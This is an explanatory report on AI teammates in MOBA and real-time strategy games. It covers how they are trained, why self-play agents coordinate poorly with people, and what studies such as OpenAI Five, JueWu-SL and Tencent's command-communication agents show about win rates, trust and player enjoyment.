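# AI teammates in real-time strategy and MOBA games: effects on player trust, enjoyment and win rates

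## What is an AI teammate in these games, and how is playing with one judged?

An AI teammate is a program that controls one player's place on a team in a multiplayer game, on the same side as at least one human. Game companies have long shipped simple versions, usually called bots. Since the late 2010s, research groups have also trained far stronger ones, a few of which have beaten professional players. In most of that research, the programs played against people. Much less of it put programs and people on the same team and measured whether the team won and whether the person enjoyed playing with the program and trusted it.

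The games are mostly multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs), such as Valve's Dota 2, Riot Games' League of Legends and Tencent's Honor of Kings, along with real-time strategy (RTS) games such as Blizzard's StarCraft II.

### How a match works

In a MOBA, two teams, usually of five players, start at opposite ends of a map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who has a few special abilities. Epic Games Store's *How TiMi Makes Honor of Kings the World's Most Played Mobile MOBA* compares the map to a square with an X through it, with the bases in two of the corners and a river along the diagonal that separates them. Three lanes connect the bases, and defensive towers, or turrets, stand along each lane. Both bases regularly send out groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called minions, which walk down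 the lanes and give the heroes cover from the towers. The area between the lanes is the jungle, where neutral monsters give gold or a temporary boost to whoever kills them.

Gold buys equipment, and experience from nearby kills raises a hero's level, so an early lead tends to grow. When a hero dies, the team fights four against five until a timer runs down, and the timer gets longer as the match goes on. Heroes also specialise. Some absorb damage, others deal a lot of it but die quickly, and a healer can win very little alone. A bad teammate therefore makes the other four much less likely to win, and they can't replace that teammate or leave without a penalty in most modes.

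All this forces players to agree within seconds on where to be. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study from Tencent, separates micro-operations (aiming, dodging, timing an ability) from macro-strategies, which are team-level intentions such as going to kill the dragon. The study found that 80% of macro-strategies in replays of expert Honor of Kings players finish within 20 seconds. Players announce these intentions with signals. They drag a button onto the mini-map, a small overview of the battlefield in the corner of the screen, and teammates see a yellow circle at that spot. Other buttons stand for attack, retreat and assemble. Players can also use voice or text, but typing during a fight is likely to get their character killed.

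RTS games came first, and the MOBA grew out of a fan-made map for the original StarCraft. An RTS player runs an economy and an army rather than a single hero, sending workers for resources, choosing between more workers and more soldiers, and commanding dozens of units at once, without turns. Allies each have their own base and army, so they help one another mostly by timing attacks together and coming to each other's defense, and a player can hold out for a while after an ally is overrun. The standard competitive match in StarCraft II is one against one, so it has no teammates.

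### What makes a program a teammate

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written with military teams in mind, gives a usable test for whether an AI system is a teammate. Team members share a goal, have roles and depend on each other, and an AI system belongs only if its work is interdependent with theirs and it has some autonomy in doing it. A soldier relies heavily on a gun or a map, but neither is a member of the team. Few people would call minions teammates either, although they fight on the player's side. A program that plays one of the five heroes on a team easily passes the test. This report uses "companion" for software that only advises a player what to buy or where to go, since it does not take a player's place in the match.

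The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks it raises expectations that designers can't meet, leaving users misled or disappointed. He prefers "supertools." The National Academies committee kept the word but conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what an effective teammate has to do. In a MOBA, the word is literally accurate, since the program fills a slot that a person would otherwise fill. But Shneiderman's worry still applies, because players will tend to expect the program to help as a person would.

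### Four ways to build one

Scripted bots follow rules that programmers write by hand. Ludington and Coakley described Riot's method in 2023 on */dev*, the company's developer blog. A behaviour tree holds branches for tasks such as fighting, escaping, moving, jungling and buying items, and the program evaluates the highest-priority actions first. The drawback is the labour involved, because League then had 163 champions (its name for heroes), and each might need its own adjustments in each game mode. Riot's previous bots covered only a small part of the roster. They also sent two champions to the top lane and none to the jungle, a line-up that new players would rarely see in games with other people.

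A second method is imitation, in which a program learns from recordings to predict what a human would do. Gao and colleagues used it for one component of their agent. They picked random moments from replays of top-1% players and paired what a hero could observe at each moment with the hero's position 20 seconds later, on a map divided into 144 squares. A neural network trained on these pairs learns to predict where a good player would go next. Imitation can also produce a complete player, such as JueWu-SL, described in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020). It learned both strategy and hero control from human play and reached the level of High King, a high rank in Honor of Kings.

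In reinforcement learning, a program plays the game, collects points for what happens, and shifts towards the actions that earned more, without needing examples of the right move. It learns mostly through self-play, with copies of itself as both teammates and opponents. The developers decide what earns points. The table that Gao and colleagues used gives 1 point for a kill, 1 for an assist, −1 for a death, 2.5 for destroying the enemy's base, and 0.005 for each unit of gold, but has no entry for what a human teammate would like to do.

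This training takes a lot of computing power because there are so many possible line-ups. OpenAI Five, the 2019 Dota 2 system, played with a pool of only 17 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams. With 100 heroes, the number is about 4.4 quadrillion. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a training method meant to handle the larger pool, and the strongest Honor of Kings agents build on it. Even starting from an already strong model, one stage of training for Gao and colleagues' agent used 560 graphics processors and 63,000 CPUs for 48 hours.

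The newest AI teammates use language models to interpret speech or text and turn it into a plan, usually with another program doing the moving and shooting. The examples that have got furthest with players are in shooters. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Arena Breakout: Infinite that carries out orders such as "take cover behind that tree" and answers aloud. Tencent's Peacekeeper Elite similarly pairs a large model with a bot. According to *《和平精英》亮相GDC 2026* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, its designers had noticed that players with weaker aim or social skills found competitive matches a high barrier but wanted company as much as anyone. The team therefore set out to build a partner that follows orders and is good to talk to, which is quite a different goal from winning.

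### Where players meet them

Ordinary players mostly encounter the weaker kinds, often on the opposing team. League of Legends uses bots mainly in Co-op vs AI, a practice mode in which people team up against them. In 2024, Ludington announced in */dev* that the mode's three queues would get new bots able to jungle, move between lanes and take map objectives. In custom games, which are private matches, the host can also fill places with bots. The autumn 2025 event Doom Bots, described in *Patch 25.19 Notes* (House and Cabreros, 2025), again set people against bots.

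Dota 2 puts bots on the player's own team, at least for beginners. Valve's March 2021 announcement, reproduced on SteamDB, introduced a New Player Mode with a small pool of heroes. Players can leave a match without penalty and a bot immediately replaces them, a rule GameSpot also reported. Bots also fill empty places if the queue exceeds a time limit. Valve deliberately gave them "more forgiving behavior". Blizzard's MOBA Heroes of the Storm also replaces disconnected players with bots, and one player's forum post, *Improving AFK Detection and Enhancing Leaver AI Logic*, complains that these do little more than give the enemy gold and experience. In Honor of Kings, friendly bots appear in the teaching mode, where Gao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they planned to put their trained agents.

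Practice with bots may not carry over to play with people. Ludington and Coakley reported that newcomers to League did not improve their chances of winning by playing Co-op vs AI games before their first match against humans, no matter how many they played. They gave no figures, and the comparison is weak because the people who stay longest in practice may be the ones who find the game hardest. The comparison also involved the old bots, which the company has since replaced.

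### Winning

Win rate is easy to misread because it depends on the opponent as well as the teammates. In a study by Gao and colleagues, people played Honor of Kings alongside the study's standard agent, which did not exchange signals with anyone. Their opponents were five copies of that agent, which is as strong as a program that easily beats high-level humans. Teams of one human and four agents (1H+4A) won 42% of their matches with a top-1% player and 23% with a top-30% player. Teams of three top-1% players and two agents (3H+2A) won 8%. Five agents should win about half their matches against five identical agents, so these figures mostly show how much weaker a team became when people replaced agents. The same players and agents would probably win much more often against an ordinary human team.

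The Elo system, which the study also used to rank teams made up only of agents, expresses the dependence exactly. If a team has rating $R$ and its opponent $R_{opp}$, then

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{opp} - R)/400}}$$

A 42% win rate puts the mixed team about 56 points below the machine team. Against an opponent 200 points weaker than the machines, the same five would expect to win about 70%. (This treats a team's strength as one number, which is only roughly true in a game where styles clash.)

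The sample size also limits how precise the win rates are. Each participant played 20 matches in the 1H+4A format, spread over three types of agent. If the split was even, each win rate for 15 players is based on about 100 matches, and chance alone could move it by eight to ten percentage points in either direction.

### Enjoyment and trust

Enjoyment and preference are measured by what players report after a match. Gao and colleagues asked players for an overall preference on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), and asked separately how reasonably the agents responded to signals and how reasonable the agents' own signals were. Preference is not quite the same as enjoyment, because a player may rate a teammate as excellent and still find that there was nothing left for them to do.

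People use the word "trust" for several things. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions require something to be at stake, so following a teammate into the enemy's jungle, where an ambush may be waiting, involves much more trust than walking behind the same teammate through your own base.

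Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A questionnaire measures stated trust, while reliance shows up in play, for instance in the share of an agent's signals that a player acts on. The two don't always match. The only human on a team with four agents may follow them to the dragon with no confidence in them, because staying behind would be worse, and a player who trusts a signal may ignore it because they are busy surviving.

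Neither measure shows whether the trust is warranted, so a high score on a trust questionnaire is not necessarily a good result. Suppose an agent's call to fight is sound with probability $p$, a sound call raises the chance of winning by $b$, and a bad one lowers it by $c$. Following the call improves the chance of winning on average only if $pb > (1-p)c$, or $p > c/(b+c)$. If a sound call adds 6 percentage points and a bad one subtracts 9, the agent has to be right more than 60% of the time. A player would then be trusting too much by following an agent that is right half the time, and too little by ignoring one that is right 80% of the time.

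### How the studies work

Gao and colleagues used a within-participant design, in which every person tries every type of agent. Differences in how harshly people rate or how well they play therefore affect all the agents alike, which matters a lot with only 30 participants. However, one match affects how players judge the next, since a mediocre teammate looks good after a terrible one. Random ordering spreads this effect across the agents but does not remove it.

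The researchers also did not tell participants which type of agent they had, so that a label could not sway the ratings. But the standard agent never sent signals while the others did, so an attentive player could probably tell it apart within a minute or two. Participants also knew from the consent form that all their teammates and opponents were machines, so the ratings can be used to compare machines with each other but not with humans.

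A rating given just after a win is even harder to interpret. Participants received $5 per match and another $2 if they won, then scored their teammates. A rating of 5 might reflect good cooperation, pleasure at the victory and the money, or a reasonable inference that a winning team must have had good members. An agent that wins more often gets more of its ratings after wins, so its average would rise even if it were no better to play with. Comparing only the ratings from lost matches would help, but it would not fully solve the problem, because a strong agent's losses are disproportionately matches in which something else went wrong, often the human's own performance.

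## Can an agent trained only against copies of itself play alongside people?

OpenAI Five and the strongest Honor of Kings agents learned mainly through self-play, in matches where every teammate was another copy of the agent. When such an agent first plays with a person, it has no experience of teammates who play differently. Experiments in a simpler game show that this lowers scores. There is much less evidence from MOBAs, and the best-known case went better than its developers had expected.

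### Why a strong opponent can be a weak partner

In self-play, an agent's teammates are copies that change as it does. Training therefore rewards actions that work with teammates who share the agent's habits, without testing whether those actions work with anyone else.

Training only against copies of itself does an agent little harm against opponents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate why with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies well. The partner blunders and both get 1, the lowest score available. An agent that plans for perfect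 play can therefore only gain from an opponent's mistakes, but it can lose badly from a partner's.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a result from game theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so odd habits do no harm against an optimal opponent. A MOBA is such a game if you count each team as one player. Within a team, though, the players win or lose together, so the result doesn't apply and odd habits can do harm.

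Teammates can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two teammates must each choose, without communicating, between killing the dragon and pushing a lane. They score 1 if they choose the same plan and 0 if they don't. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent chooses the dragon. In self-play its teammate has the same $q$, so choosing the dragon earns $q$ on average and choosing the lane earns $1-q$. If luck early in training raises $q$ to 0.55, choosing the dragon earns slightly more, so the algorithm raises $q$ further, which increases the dragon's advantage. The agent ends up choosing the dragon every time and scores 1 with its copy. A second training run might just as easily settle on the lane. That agent would also score 1 with its copy, but the two agents would score 0 together.

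Now give the dragon agent a human teammate who chooses the lane 70% of the time. If an agent chooses the lane with probability $a$, the pair's average score is

$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

The dragon agent has $a = 0$ and scores 0.3. An agent that has learned the human's habit always chooses the lane and scores 0.7. An agent that imitates the human exactly, with $a = 0.7$, scores 0.58, so the best partner for a person isn't necessarily a copy of that person. To do better than 0.7, the agent has to find out what the human is about to do this time, by watching their movements or exchanging signals.

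Researchers call an arbitrary habit of this kind a convention, and they call playing well with an unfamiliar partner zero-shot coordination. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method that stops agents from relying on a choice between interchangeable options. The method helps little when there are only two identical plans, because partners have to guess and earn 0.5 on average. If there is also a distinctive third plan worth 0.9, both partners can settle on it without having met. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) still describes self-play as often producing arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

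### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The study used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily bump into each other and a divided one where neither can finish a soup alone.

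The researchers compared three types of agent. One learned by self-play and another by playing with a population of similar agents. For the third, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a neural network to imitate the players in half of the recordings, and used reinforcement learning to train an agent with that network as its partner. This third agent corresponds to the one that scores 0.7 in the example above, since it learns the best response to human habits rather than the habits themselves.

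For the simulated tests, the researchers used the other half of the recordings to build a stand-in for a human partner. The self-play agent did very well with its own copy but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with human data did far better with the stand-in than the self-play agent did. The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best of the others in the remaining two. The effect of agent type was statistically significant ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$), as was the advantage of the agent trained with human data over the self-play agent ($p = .01$).

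The failures were much like the dragon agent's. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and would wait there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would usually go round in only one direction, and it kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the people adapted, for example by learning which route the agent always took with a finished soup and staying out of its way. If so, the score understates the mismatch because the human compensated for it. A player might well find having to do so annoying, even when the team does fine.

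It was also unclear whether the agent had benefited from the human data itself or only from variety, since an imitation of a person behaves erratically and so exposes an agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but said that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance. Strouse, McKee and colleagues later showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that variety could help a lot. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to play with all of these frozen copies, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. In a pool like that, some partners go for the dragon, some go for the lane, and some barely know how to play, so an agent can't do well with all of them by sticking to one plan.

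In this study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered more soups on average than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with an imitation of people (every $p < 0.001$). Participants also preferred it to each of the others, and their comments suggest why. One complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

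The agent needed unskilled partners in its training pool. When Strouse and colleagues trained it with only the finished versions, its deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner acting at random. An agent that has played only with experts copes badly with beginners, which is worrying for MOBAs, where bots mostly meet beginners. The comparison with human data was less fair, because the researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen, against about 16 in the earlier study. A better imitation of human play might have narrowed the gap.

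Training with partners that vary only in skill can leave an agent unprepared for human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, in which a human partner used only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. All the partners in its training pool had learned to maximise the score, so none of them preferred tomatoes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trained an agent on deliberately different conventions and tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner. The result was barely significant ($p = 0.045$) and comes from a single kitchen, but it suggests that an agent can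 be a better partner than an expert human.

Tests with people remain rare because they are expensive. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), researchers increasingly use imitations of human play instead. Carroll and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since the advantage they found with a simulated partner was larger than the one they later found with real people.

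### OpenAI Five on mixed teams

OpenAI Five is the MOBA case closest to a pure test of self-play. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes on a team, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The latest version played against itself in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%, but it never had older versions as teammates. Strouse and colleagues' method later used old versions as partners.

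Two features of the training may have made up for some of this. OpenAI randomised the heroes, their equipment, their starting strength and the lanes they were supposed to stay in, so Five at least had teammates with different abilities in different places. It also made the heroes share their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ by its own actions and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the algorithm gives it

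$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that OpenAI called team spirit. It started at 0.3 and had reached 1 by the end. A death costs the hero who dies 1 point. With $\tau = 0$, an agent loses 1 point when its own hero dies and nothing when a teammate does. With $\tau = 1$, it loses 0.2 points in either case, so it has no reason to save itself at a teammate's expense.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. A match between two mixed teams followed (Vazquez, 2019, *A.I.-Powered Dota 2 Team Beats World Champions, Now Taking On Challengers*). *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) lists Sheever and Blitz on one side and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other, all well-known Dota commentators. Three copies of Five completed each team, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human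 teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI's account omits the result, but with the same agents on both sides, the result could not show whether they were good teammates.

OpenAI had considered a match like this for the previous August's world championship but assumed that it would need special training. The company was very surprised at how well Five managed without any. Its testers said they felt supported by their AI teammates, learned from them and generally had fun. Sheever said of the AI playing the hero Viper that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" and that he had believed in her. "I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates," she said.

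The shared reward is a simpler explanation for the sacrifice than belief. By Sheever's account, Viper died backing her up in a move that turned out to be a mistake. During training, a teammate who charged in was always a copy of Five, whose attacks were usually sound, so joining in would have helped. Viper's death may therefore have come from the mismatch, with the agent treating Sheever as if she played like Five. Nobody seems to have checked this. If it is right, people can find a coordination failure endearing when the agent is too ready to follow them. The self-play cooks in Overcooked made the opposite error and blocked people's way.

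The testers' reports are weak evidence. OpenAI chose what to publish, and does not say how many testers there were or what it asked them. The testers were also playing with something new and famous that hardly anyone else could play with at the time.

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against Five or with it in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. In the competitive games, Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Berner and colleagues count 3,193 opposing teams, 29 of which won at least once (Player.One, a gaming news site, says 22). They disclose that people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some of them straight after the choice of heroes. Without those, Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. One team was responsible for 10 of the 42 defeats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had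 switched off learning for the event, so a team that found a weakness could keep using it.

Many more games were cooperative. OpenAI's final count, quoted by Engadget, was 35,466 cooperative games and 30,937 human players across both modes. (Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players and don't explain the difference.) WIN.gg reports that 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode. That is about 1.9 games per person if each game had one human, and more if some had several, so a fair number of people must have played again. They may have enjoyed the first game, or they may just have wanted to play more before the four-day event ended.

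Neither OpenAI's count nor the technical paper gives a win rate for the cooperative games, and the company does not appear to have published a survey of the players. The 35,466 games show that Five could fill places on mixed teams on a large scale. They do not show whether people won more often with Five than with human teammates, whether they trusted it, or whether most of them liked it as much as Sheever did.

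Even a high win rate would have been hard to interpret, because Five's agents were so good individually. Suppose a team in the dragon-or-lane example also gets 2 points for what an ordinary player does alone and 4 for what a superhuman agent does alone. The agent that always goes for the dragon then contributes 4.3 points on average, while an ordinary player who knows the human's habits contributes only 2.7. The team is better off with the agent, although the agent coordinates less than half as well. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2019 that the good results of mixed teams in Dota may have come from the AI's individual ability and not from coordination with people. Keeping the opponent fixed and replacing agents with people one at a time would help separate the two. Gao and colleagues' tests in Honor of Kings came close to this, but the people in them were also weaker players than the agents.

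### JueWu-SL with four human teammates

The Honor of Kings agent JueWu-SL should suffer less from the mismatch because it learned by imitating human players. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* reports that the agent's developers at Tencent used about 120,000 games by top-1% players for each hero. Those players were always responding to human teammates, so the agent learned habits that fit playing with people.

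The developers tested this by putting one agent on a team with four players at King level, the game's second-highest rank, against five other King-level players. The human players changed from match to match. When the agent played DiaoChan, a mage, its team won 70% of 40 matches, and the agent dealt more than 30% of the team's damage to enemy heroes.

An agent only as good as another King-level player would have won about half of these matches. With 40 matches, the true win rate plausibly lies between roughly 55% and 82%, so the agent very probably made its team stronger. This is better evidence than anything from Arena's cooperative mode, because the people on both teams were at the same level and the agent was the only planned difference between the teams.

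It is less clear whether the agent won through teamwork. The developers attribute its good collaboration to the human training data. But a full team of JueWu-SL agents also won eight of ten matches against a group of people ranked well above ordinary Kings, so the single agent was quite possibly the best player on its team. (Both defeats came when the humans invaded the agents' jungle early. The developers then retrained the agents on such fights, and they won the last four matches.) The damage figure doesn't settle the question, because although an equal share would be 20%, a mage should deal more than a teammate whose job is to absorb damage or heal. For other heroes, the developers say only that performance was similar.

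The developers did not report how the four human teammates rated the agent. They also did not test a self-play agent of equal strength in its place, as Carroll and colleagues' comparison of training methods would suggest. Without this comparison, the 70% figure doesn't measure how much learning from people helps a MOBA agent.

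## Does exchanging commands with AI teammates help a team win?

In the dragon-or-lane example, an agent that knew its teammate's habits scored 0.7 because it still had to guess the teammate's choice. If the teammate signalled that choice first and the agent followed it, the pair would score 1 every time. Calls are harder to handle in a real match, where some plans are better than others and people often propose bad ones. For example, an agent that joins every fight a beginner calls for will spend much of the match waiting to respawn.

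Gao and colleagues designed Meta-Command Communication (MCC) for Honor of Kings. It lets people and agents send each other plans through the game's ordinary signals, and each agent estimates which plan is worth following. Top-1% players won 54% of their matches with MCC agents, against 42% with similar agents that ignored signals and sent none. This still seems to be the main test of commands in a MOBA, but it was small, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

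### What a command contains

A meta-command, written $\langle L, E, T \rangle$, specifies a place to go, an event to bring about there, and a time limit. The place is a cell in a 12-by-12 grid laid over the map. The time limit is always 20 seconds, which is long enough to carry out most macro-strategies. For example, "Come and kill the dragon" becomes the dragon's cell, an attack on the dragon, and 20 seconds.

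When an agent accepts a human's command, only the place really binds it. The system discards the event the human asked for and substitutes whatever the agent was trained to favour there. Gao and colleagues did this because the game has far too many possible events to design a separate reward for each. An agent that accepts a call to the dragon will probably attack the dragon, but it may instead attack an enemy hero standing there. "Defend this tower" and "retreat to this tower" would amount to the same command, because they name the same place.

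### How the agents make, follow and choose commands

MCC uses three neural networks, which the researchers trained one after another. The first is the imitation network described earlier, which predicts where a top-1% player would go next. It gives each agent its own plan in the same form as a human command. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much these plans differed from those of expert players. The divergence fell from 4.96 to 0.44 during training.

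The network learned from players' movements, though, not their signals. Players don't signal every movement, and they sometimes signal plans that nobody carries out, so the network's output is closer to a good player's intentions than to their messages.

The second network carries commands out. It started as a copy of WuKong, Tencent's earlier Honor of Kings agent, and received an extra reward for approaching the commanded place. If $d_t$ is the agent's distance from that place at step $t$, the extra reward is

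$$r^{int}_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

The agent earns 1 for each unit it moves closer and loses 1 for each unit it moves away. Over a whole command, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance (ignoring a small discount on later rewards), so walking back and forth gains it nothing. The ordinary rewards for kills, gold and so on still apply.

A weight, $\alpha$, sets how much the extra reward counts. When Gao and colleagues made it very large, the agents completed almost every command but won far fewer matches, since following some commands got them killed. The researchers settled on $\alpha = 16$, at which the agents completed 82% of commands, close to the human rate of 80%, and still won about half their matches against the best earlier agents.

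The third network, the selector, decides which command to follow. For every command an agent has received, it estimates the return

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i R_{t+iT}\right], \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T_L} r_{t+i} + \beta \sum_{j=T_L}^{T} r_{t+j}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary game reward, $T_L$ is the moment the agent arrives at the place, and $T$ is the end of the 20 seconds. $R$ is what the agent earns on the way plus $\beta$ times what it earns after arriving. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 because reaching the dragon is of little use if nobody kills it. $G$ adds the value of the commands that will follow, each counting slightly less than the one before because of the discount $\gamma$.

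Suppose an agent can stay in the top lane and earn 0.6 points from minions. It is already there, so this is worth $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. A human calls it to the dragon. It would earn 0.1 on the way, then either gain 1 point if the attack succeeds or lose 1 by dying if it fails. If the attack succeeds with probability $p$, the call is worth

$$0.1 + 2\,(p - (1-p)) = 4p - 1.9$$

This is more than 1.2 only if $p$ is above 0.775. The agent should therefore refuse a call that is more likely than not to succeed, if the odds are only 60 or 70%. (The point values are invented, and the example leaves out later commands.)

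The selector learned through self-play, without human players, in matches where each agent sent its plan to the others with a probability of 0.8 every 20 seconds. Carroll and colleagues modelled their agent's training partner on human behavior, whereas Gao and colleagues modelled only the messages on it and kept AI agents as the partners. The selector therefore learned the value of a command from how highly skilled agents responded to it, and may overrate a fight that requires a much weaker human to take part.

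Commands to neighbouring cells on the map usually mean much the same thing, so the selector processes the grid as an image and learns features that nearby cells share. When Gao and colleagues removed the image processing and the part that combines it with the rest of the match information, the agents' response rate to commands dropped by 20%. Removing the part that directly compares each command with the state of the match reduced both the response rate and the win rate.

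### One dragon call from signal to fight

A human playing in the middle lane sees that the dragon is free and drags the attack button onto it on the mini-map. The game turns this into a data record. A hand-written converter extracts the place and the event and sends them to the four agents as a meta-command.

Each agent also has a plan from its own imitation network. In the test with people, the researchers did not let agents signal to one another, so each agent had to choose between its own plan and the human's. A healthy agent in the jungle near the river is close to the dragon, and its selector scores the dragon higher than the monsters it was about to kill. An agent in the top lane is far away, and a large group of enemy minions is approaching its tower, so its selector scores clearing the minions higher and the agent stays.

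Both agents keep their chosen command for the next 20 seconds, or 300 game steps. At each step, the execution network picks a movement, attack or ability. The jungle agent walks to the dragon's cell and does what its training favours there, ideally attacking the dragon. If an enemy appears before the 20 seconds are over, the agent can fight or dodge, but it does not choose a new command until then.

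The agents also send commands to human players. Every 20 seconds, the system picks a human player at random and scores all the agents' plans from that player's position. The agent with the highest-scoring plan then sends it to the player as an ordinary signal, which the player can ignore. The signal therefore suggests where the player's own hero would be most useful, which may not be where the agent most needs help.

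### Win rates with people on the team

The researchers first tested teams made up only of agents, with each version playing 600 matches against WuKong. The standard agent, which follows only its own plan, won 49.2%. An agent that picked a command at random won 18.5%, and one that followed the nearest command won 39.5%. MCC agents won 57.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54 to 62%. Commands therefore helped these teams only when the agents chose well among them, and bad choices lowered the win rate sharply.

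For the test with people, the game's provider recruited 30 players with more than three years' experience, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. They played with standard, random and MCC agents, always against five standard agents. Gao and colleagues increased the agents' total reaction time from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to top human players.

The opponents were still strong. When it plays at full speed, the standard agent is about as strong as the system that Tencent presented in 2020. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), that system won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players.

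The mixed teams won the following shares of their matches:

| Agent teammates | One top-30% player (1H+4A) | One top-1% player (1H+4A) | Two top-1% players (2H+3A) | Three top-1% players (3H+2A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| MCC | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Five standard agents would win 50% of games, so the row for standard agents shows how much each human lowers the team's win rate. The first top-1% player lowers it by 8 percentage points, the second by another 16 and the third by another 18. A single top-30% player lowers it by 27 points, more than three times as much as a single top-1% player.

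Win rates understate how quickly the damage grows because they can't fall below zero. Replacing one agent with a top-1% player lowers the team's rating by about 56 Elo points, replacing a second lowers it by another 126, and replacing a third by another 243. If people were simply weaker than agents and players' strengths added up, each replacement should lower the rating by about the same amount. The growing drops suggest that something else also goes wrong. Perhaps the remaining agents have fewer teammates who play as they expect, or two agents can't make up for three people's mistakes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the size of the last drop is especially uncertain because the 8% win rate represents very few wins.

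Teams' win rates were 10 to 14 percentage points higher with MCC agents than with standard agents in every column. One top-1% player and four MCC agents won 54% of the time, about as often as five standard agents would have. In that sense, communication made up for the whole drop in win rate from including a human. Five MCC agents that can signal to one another do better still, beating WuKong 57.8% of the time.

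An agent that picks commands at random did worse than a standard agent in every comparison. The win rate was 28% instead of 42% with one top-1% player, and 5% instead of 23% with a top-30% player. Being able to send signals to teammates therefore doesn't help if those teammates cannot tell which ones to follow.

### How certain is the improvement?

Gao and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but give no confidence intervals for these win rates. If each 1H+4A win rate is based on about 100 matches, as estimated earlier, the 95% intervals are about 32 to 52% for the standard agent's 42% and about 44 to 64% for MCC's 54%.

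What matters is the difference between the two. With $n = 100$ matches for each agent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{100} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

The 12-point improvement therefore has a 95% interval from about −2 to 26 points, so on its own it could be luck ($p \approx 0.09$). The 14-point improvement for top-30% players has an interval from about 1 to 27. Averaging the two groups gives an improvement of 13 points, with an interval from about 4 to 22. This is fairly good evidence that MCC helped, but the benefit could be quite small or very large.

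These intervals treat every match as independent, although the same 15 players appear repeatedly. If some players used signals much better than others, the result for players in general is less certain. But each player tried every type of agent, which removes some of the noise from differences in skill. The advantage over random agents is much clearer. For top-1% players it is 26 points, with an interval from about 13 to 39.

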